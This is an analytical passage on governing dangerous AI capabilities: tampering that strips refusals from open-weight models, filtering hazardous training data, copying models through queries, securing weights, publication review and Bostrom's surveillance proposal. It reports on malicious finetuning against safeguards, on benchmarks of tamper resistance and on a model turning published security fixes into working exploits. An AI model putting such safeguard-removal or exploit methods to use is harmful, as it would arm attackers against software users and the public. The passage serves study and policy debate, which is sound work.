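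OpenAI's result also applies only to gpt-oss, which other open models have since outperformed. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as published, so an attacker who altered the model would presumably be blocked even less often.

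### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to train a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. If the training data contains nothing about a topic, removing the model's refusals does little to help an attacker.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program first searched the documents for words on a list. The strictest version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a gentler version, a small language model re-examined some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

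The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, from papers on the dangerous topics. The filtered models still performed poorly, whereas safeguards that developers add after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards.

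This is the best result so far for a safeguard that stays in the weights. But the tampering took only 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least 7,000 times as much to spend. Training a model the size of gpt-oss costs more per step, so the difference in the amount of training would be smaller than the difference in budget. Even so, the experiment does not show that filtering would hold against a determined organisation.

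The measurements are also indirect. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons, and found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even on the improved tests, a low score shows that a model lacks certain facts, but the model might still be able to help an attacker.

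The most important weakness of the filtered models is that they can use the missing information if somebody supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model connected to a search engine could look up such texts itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the internal processing of dangerous topics, made the models worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

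O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous knowledge is scattered or hard to find, and least when a single available document contains it. It also helps less with skills than with facts. Repairing a program takes much the same knowledge as breaking into it, and nobody has shown how to filter out the ability to break in without losing the ability to repair.

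Filtering out only part of the training text on a subject may not reduce a model's knowledge of it. OpenAI had cut several biology-related parts of gpt-oss's training text by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found no drop in gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. A model trained on half as many textbooks may still learn most of the subject, because the books repeat one another.

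### Safeguards that resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. A separate program graded the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied.

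All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and co-authors, which found that developers of defences against tampering had often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers broke the best defences within several hundred. Outside testers try attacks that the developers did not prepare for. For the same reason, the finding that filtering withstood 10,000 steps should count as provisional until outsiders have made a serious effort to defeat it.

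*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers from Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a newer defence that alternates between simulating a long attack on a model and training the model to stay safe under it. The researchers tested it on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answered was 53% to 68% lower than with the next-best method.

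Those percentages come from one of the three sets of harmful examples that the researchers used for their attacks. The results for the other two were less impressive.

| Examples used in the attack | Harmful requests answered, next-best method | Harmful requests answered, new method |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 39% to 59% | 18% to 27% |
| Second set | 30% to 68% | 19% to 48% |
| Third set | 25% to 76% | 16% to 71% |

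An attacker can choose the third set, so the bottom row is the most relevant. A model that answers 71% of harmful requests is hardly safer than one that answers 76%.

Even against a much better defence, tampering has to succeed only once. If removing the safeguards cost $100,000, nearly every individual user would be deterred, but one person who paid could publish the result, and everyone else would get it for free. Removal therefore has to be too expensive for the richest person willing to share the result, which is much harder to achieve than deterring the typical user. Filtering has the same weakness, but it is still worth doing because it can delay the first success and because some attackers will keep their version private.

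### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy a model's abilities without having its weights, although most of these precautions assume that abilities spread only when the weights do. In *distillation*, the developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The second model learns to respond like the first.

An early example was Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford built in 2023. They spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them. In a small blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. Researchers at Berkeley reported later that year that such imitations mostly copied the stronger model's style and gained little factual knowledge outside the topics the examples covered.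 Copying works better if the imitator already has a capable model and a large, well-chosen set of questions.

In September 2026 US authorities warned that six China-based firms had copied capabilities from American models by querying them on a large scale. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim, because the evidence is in the American companies' customer records. Similar answering styles are weak evidence of copying, since models trained on the same public internet, which is now full of AI-written text, tend to sound alike.

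Such copying is hard to stop, probably because it involves little data and can resemble ordinary use. Suppose a firm wants ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token. The answers would total 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth of a terabyte of weights. A limit on outgoing traffic that delayed the weights by three months would delay these answers by less than four days, and such a limit could not be used anyway on machines that serve millions of customers. If the firm spread its questions over 10,000 accounts and 90 days, each account would ask about 11 a day, as an ordinary customer might.

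Guarding the weights is therefore necessary, but it does not by itself keep a model's capabilities from spreading. It still helps, because a thief with the weights has the complete model within hours, while someone who copies the model by questioning it needs months of access, a good model to start from and a lot of computing, and ends up with an imperfect imitation. The developer is also more likely to notice copying than a leaked file, because every question passes through the developer's own computers over weeks or months. It can look for accounts that ask related questions and close them while the copying is under way, but a more aggressive search will also block or observe more honest customers.

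If a developer imitates a closed model and publishes the weights of its own model, some of what the original developer guarded becomes permanently available. Such imitation may explain part of the short lag between closed and open models, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. The only complete protection is to offer the strongest models to very few people, which denies their benefits to everyone else.

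### What open weights make possible

To study how a model works internally, researchers need to see and change its weights, which they can't do through an online service. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best of its time. The experiments on tampering also depended on open weights. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because the developers had published them, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could try to break them. Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model, so they have to rely on the company's claims that it would resist tampering.

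Tse, Galeev and colleagues list several practical benefits. People can run an open-weight model without a reliable internet connection, or where the law requires data to stay on the premises. They can adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Countries and firms that can't afford to train a leading model can build on one, which leaves less power with the few that can. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument because it publishes its models' weights. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no such interest, also accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

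Hugging Face gave an example in July 2026. An intruder using an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials for internal services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The company cut off the intruder and wanted an AI model to help analyse the records of the attack. Forlini reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that the safeguards of American models hindered this analysis. Such records contain the attacker's commands, so a model trained to refuse help with hacking may fail to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

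The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a second benefit, that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the records left the company's systems.

Privacy is a stronger argument for open weights than the absence of refusals. Commercial developers could solve the problem of refusals by verifying their customers' identities and giving security teams a less restricted model. They could not so easily offer the same privacy, because customers would still have to send their secrets to another company's computers. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work on attacks, but this also worried the American evaluators.

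Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this claim overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

An experiment by Epoch AI in October 2026 supports Papadatos on the question of speed. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its code but had not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws earlier, but users are protected only after they receive the update. Wider access may favor whichever side acts on a discovery faster, and for software that updates slowly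 that is usually the attacker.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Supporters of release often respond to such examples by pointing out that attackers already have other tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines the *marginal risk* of a model as the amount it adds to the risk from what people can already get. If *R*₀ is the risk without the release and *R*₁ the risk with it, the marginal risk is *R*₁ − *R*₀.

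This is the right quantity for a single decision. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of private drives, withholding another one protects nobody and gives up its benefits. It also helps prevent undue alarm, since a model that explains something dangerous adds little danger if a library book explains it just as well. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with the open models then available.

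The result depends on the baseline, however. A new open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with last month's open model. Comparing it with a closed model is misleading because the closed model's developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer does either a year later, the baseline risk falls and the open model's marginal risk rises, although the open model itself has not changed.

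The comparison fails more seriously when it is repeated. Suppose developers release any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Fifteen releases that each add 5% can all follow this rule and still more than double the risk, because 1.05^15 is about 2.08.

Epoch AI's index shows how small the steps between strong open-weight models can be.

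| Open-weight model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

No model in the table scored more than 3.6 points above the one before it, and each difference is within the measurement uncertainty. Any of the later developers could truthfully have said that its model was hard to distinguish from one already public. But the total rise from the first model to the last was 9.4 points, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. That rise is larger than the 8 points by which open models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. The index measures general ability, and risk may rise more slowly or more suddenly.

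Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single large step, so they recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. An absolute limit avoids this problem because it stays the same when somebody else publishes a model. But like any other restraint on releases, it fails as soon as one capable developer ignores it.

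## Controls before release and the surveillance they need: evidence from practice

A limit on dangerous releases has to take effect before the release, because outsiders get almost no warning and nobody can reverse it afterwards. A company can guard the information it holds, a reviewer can block a decision to publish, or a government can forbid people to produce the information.

### Guarding the weights

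RAND, an American research organisation, published the scale most often used for judging how well a company guards its models. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
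|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
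| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres meant to reach that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

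RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state agencies.

If each security layer stops nine attacks in ten and the layers fail independently, an attacker gets through two layers 1% of the time and through eight once in 100 million attempts. But if one administrator's account can switch off every layer, and attackers take over that account 1% of the time, the risk stays at 1% or higher however many layers there are.

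The experts also argued about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak in a given year is 9.5% with 1,000 people and 0.3% with 30. Requiring two people to approve any copying helps almost as much. If approvers read what they approve, a leak would then require at least two of the 1,000 to be willing in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

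OpenAI and Anthropic have published outlines of their controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restrictions on outgoing data. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, and said the controls mainly targeted sophisticated attackers other than states. Neither document gives the number of people with access, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above with real figures.

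Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as the control most specific to model weights. It called the limits preliminary and expected to eventually set them so low that thieves would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected.

How low a company can set limits on outgoing data depends on how much it has to send to customers. Suppose one running copy of a model produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 3.2 megabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 29 days to send out. A company running 100 copies sends out 320 megabits per second, so a limit on the total alone would let the same terabyte out in seven hours. RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly, with some considering them extremely useful and nearly free, and others considering them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The example suggests that the two sides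 may have had different arrangements in mind, such as a limit on each copy and a limit on the total.

Limits on traffic do not protect the know-how behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Protecting it against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. These measures would make it much harder for researchers to learn from one another, which most of them rely on to do their jobs.

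### What an auditor could confirm

Outsiders have had to rely on the companies' own accounts for most of this. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

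The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the board committees will "aim to" meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

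As Mascellino describes them, the controls cover what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems, but not whether the weights are protected. An auditor could therefore approve everything in the accord without checking whether an employee can copy the weights.

If a company did ask an auditor to check how well it protects its model weights, the auditor could count the people with access, check that the logs are complete, and stage attempts to take the file, as RAND recommends from security level 4 (SL4) upwards. If the company catches all of 30 staged attempts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of attempts of that kind. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the company to catch all of about 300 attempts, and a real attacker may try something the auditor did not think of. An auditor also cannot confirm that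 no copy has been stolen, because a past theft may have left no trace.

Outside assessors can see more when they work on a developer's premises, and nothing they inspect has to leave the site. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. On-site work also gives more people inside knowledge, so assessors need the same vetting as staff.

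### Reviewing the decision to publish

American scientists may publish most fundamental research without asking permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report to Congress, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the government can bar publication of such research only by classifying it. Officials mostly use their control over funding instead.

After the dispute over bird flu papers in 2012, the US government asked funding agencies, institutions and scientists to review risky biological research regularly. The White House issued a stricter policy in May 2024. Under it, the lead scientist judges whether a project falls into one of two risk categories, a committee at the institution checks that judgement, and the funding agency approves a plan to reduce the risk. A government department also reviews projects that might make a pathogen more capable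 of causing a pandemic. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal money for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime.

Under such a system, the scientist who wants to do the work and the employer who benefits from it decide first. They know the work best but also have the strongest reasons to call it harmless. The system's reach also depends on federal funding. Around 2016, a Canadian laboratory funded by a private American company rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had probably died out. The American funding rules did not apply. A committee at the journal *PLOS ONE* judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the paper appeared in January 2018. Trump's order also asked for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which suggests that officials saw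 the same gap.

International publishing complicates review, even of government-funded research. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that both bird flu groups had submitted their papers to journals abroad, the Dutch team to an American journal and the American team to a British one. If one of the three countries had banned publication, a journal in another could still have printed the paper.

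In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues argue that biosecurity rules, which mostly concern dangerous materials, are poorly suited to dangerous information. In one of their cases, Californian scientists reported in 2013 what they took to be a new botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories later found an existing antitoxin that did. The secrecy probably delayed this correction, because few outsiders could check the claim. In another case, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile unexpectedly produced a deadlier mouse virus, and a review of their plans beforehand might well have found nothing to worry about.

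Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists look for hazards before they start, ask how much a result would help defenders compared with attackers, and publish in whatever way disadvantages attackers most. This advice is sensible, but the Congressional Research Service notes that there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

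The US government has stronger powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent officials show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some covered inventions that the government had not paid for.

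The government cannot always make these orders last. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device he had developed at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within two months. The law also covers only what inventors submit. A company that prefers trade secrets never applies for a patent, a scientist can post a finding without applying, and an inventor abroad may be outside American jurisdiction.

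*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes a presidential order of June 2026 that gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain AI models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Even 14 days is far more warning than an outsider would get of an upload, but it depends on the developer's cooperation and does not cover leaks.

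A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs to be more cautious than one who keeps them. Tse and colleagues propose a lower threshold for concern about dangerous abilities in tests before an open release. If a closed developer can block 90% of harmful uses after release and an open developer can block none, the open developer would have to stop at a model one tenth as dangerous to accept the same expected harm. In practice the developer usually makes this decision alone, and no agreed rules require the sender of a first message to another star to consult anybody.

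### Forbidding production

By the time anyone reviews a publication, somebody already has the information. A ban on production avoids that problem, because there are no weights to guard if nobody trains a model. Such a ban is also the only one of these controls that footprint monitoring still helps to enforce, since a large training run is hard to hide.

For biology this works less well, since a laboratory doing a dangerous experiment can look like any other. The US government has relied on its role as a funder instead. From October 2014 to December 2017 it stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. *Nature* reported that the pause halted 21 projects, and that officials later let ten of them resume as exceptions. Officials therefore judged about half of the projects covered by the original definition to be worth continuing.

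A ban on large training runs would also stop harmless work, as Barnett concedes. Let *q* be the share of forbidden runs that would have produced a dangerous model, *H* the harm from such a model, and *B* the benefit of a harmless one. The ban does more good than harm if

*H*/*B* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If one run in 20 is dangerous, the harm has to be more than 19 times the benefit for a ban to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions will easily accept that it is, but someone who expects the next model only to speed up medical research will not. If the ban is temporary, *B* is only the benefit lost through the delay, and the condition is much easier to meet.

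A ban would also prevent people from learning things they can learn only by building models, such as which safeguards fail. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and inspectors would gradually lose the ability to enforce it as training methods improve.

### How long a secret has to last

Security measures have to work every year, so the risk of a leak accumulates over time, as risks do during the long reflection. If the chance of a leak is 1% each year, the chance of a century without one is 37%. The table shows the chances for other rates and periods.

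| Yearly chance of a leak | No leak in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These chances are for the whole world, so if 20 organisations hold the same secret, each has to keep its yearly risk to about 0.05% for the total to be 1%.

Nobody knows the true annual rate of leaks, and this uncertainty raises the chance of a long period without one. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so that the average is still 1%. The chance of a century without a leak is then the average of 90% and 15%, or 53%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 1%. Over 1,000 years the chance is 18%, almost all of it from the case where the rate is 0.1%.

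For most secrets, the left-hand column of the table is the relevant one. A model's weights need protection only until others can download something equally capable, which now takes months. A software flaw needs to stay secret only until people have repaired it. A company with a 1% yearly risk of a leak has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for five years. Long-term secrecy matters for the rare finding that would stay dangerous indefinitely, such as an easy way to make a weapon for which there is no defence.

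Such findings would threaten a long reflection. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of a ruinous release below about one in 95,000. No institution has a record long enough to show that it can keep the risk that low. A reflection that depends on people guarding the same secrets throughout is therefore very unlikely to finish. It would have a better chance if people rarely produced such secrets, or if society could survive their release. The remaining option is to watch everyone who might release or use them.

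### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear explosive from household materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, cities could not survive.

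Physics could have turned out that way, and Bostrom sees no reason to assume that every future discovery will be harder to misuse. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, but he argues that if it does, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*, in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can settle global problems, and people have widely varying motives.

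He argues that halting technology everywhere is hardly feasible and would itself be a disaster, and that nobody can remove every malicious person. The remaining options are much stronger global governance and *preventive policing*, which stops people before they act. In its extreme form, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and decides whether to intervene.

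Money is not the main obstacle to the system. Bostrom estimates that if it cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, a little over half of that year's military spending. This is 0.8% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, and 1.2% at market exchange rates. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

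Even highly reliable policing may not be enough. Suppose a million people have the skills to carry out a ruinous act and one in 100,000 of them tries each year, making ten attempts a year. Police who stop 99.9% of these attempts would still miss one every 100 years on average, leaving a 37% chance of getting through a century without a ruinous act.

Cameras are also better suited to detecting weapons than releases of information. An officer may recognise someone assembling a device, but a person uploading a forbidden file looks like anyone else using a computer. To prevent releases of information, the system would have to read screens and private messages, and the police would have to apply it to government scientists and to themselves.

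### Objections and replies

Bostrom himself raises the first objection, that whoever runs the system could use it to suppress all opposition. He warns that even building it for emergencies creates a risk of what he calls turnkey totalitarianism. In a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states weakened partly because their people and leaders could see richer and freer countries, and that a world government would remove that comparison. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for another 1,000.

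Bostrom replies that control could be divided, so that several independent parties would have to consent before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only what a decision required. This would make a sudden seizure of power harder. But the safeguards have to last as long as the system does, so the yearly risk that they fail accumulates as in the previous table. If the chance that a faction captures the system is 0.1% each year, the chance of a capture within 1,000 years is 63%. Unlike most leaks, such a capture could permanently end a long reflection, because the new rulers could prevent anyone from questioning their values.

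The system would also flag innocent people. Even with only one false alarm per person every 1,000 years, it would flag about 22,000 people a day. The human officers in Bostrom's proposal would dismiss most of these alarms within minutes. That is a fair reply as long as the officers are honest and an alarm has no other consequences, but few existing police forces meet that standard everywhere.

Surveillance may also change the behaviour of people who are never accused of anything. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Some readers may have lost interest, but the timing suggests that many were afraid of attracting attention by reading the articles. Scientists who study pathogens or break codes to protect people would have more to fear,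 since their work looks most like an attacker's. A defender of surveillance can argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies losing some research, but that depends on whether the lost research would have produced defences against the catastrophe.

Finally, an officer must learn something about a forbidden design to recognise it, so the surveillance system would share the secret with thousands more people. The agencies that would run the system have lost dangerous information before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts attribute to the NSA. Four weeks later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a program that disabled more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

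Cryptography can reduce the need to reveal hazards in order to screen for them. SecureDNA, a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of hazards, so the companies that use it can find a match without seeing the list. The method works for known hazards that can be described exactly in software, but it can't recognise a new idea, and somebody still has to compile the list.

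SecureDNA could also serve as a model for more limited surveillance, because it checks only orders for a material that an attacker would need. When a dangerous finding is useless without unusual materials, this kind of screening provides much of the benefit of preventive policing with a small fraction of the intrusion. It does not help with software flaws or model weights, which people can use with only a computer.

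### Making a release less harmful

Defences have a large advantage over secrecy because they still work after a leak. Suppose again that the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, which makes a leak within a century 63% likely. If an undefended leak does 100 units of harm, the expected harm over the century is 63. A security programme that halves the yearly risk lowers the expected harm to 39, a defence that prevents 80% of the damage lowers it to 13, and the two together lower it to 8. Secrecy looks weaker here because over a century it mostly delays the leak, and the delay is most valuable when people use it to build the defence.

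In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative to Bostrom's surveillance. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that safety would depend less on a central authority. These measures also have ordinary benefits, so they are worth something even if the civilisation-destroying technology Bostrom warns about does not exist.

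AI companies and the US government are trying a version of this for cybersecurity. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group that included technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That month the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which also set the 30-day review, gave officials 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells such tools, but the lag of several months between closed and open models supports it.

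The window helps only defenders who act in time. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but the victims had not installed it. Defence against a disease can be slower still, because manufacturers have to make a vaccine and people have to take it, while the pathogen spreads by itself. Some defences also require the hazardous information, as researchers tracking bird flu argued in 2012.

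Bostrom's argument is strongest where no defence exists. Nobody can harden a city against a nuclear explosion, and if such a weapon became easy to make, stopping 80% of attacks would not be enough. But a government that introduces total surveillance before anyone has found such a technology will certainly reduce freedom and create a lasting risk of tyranny, all to guard against a danger that may not exist. If it waits until someone finds one, it may be too late to build the surveillance system.
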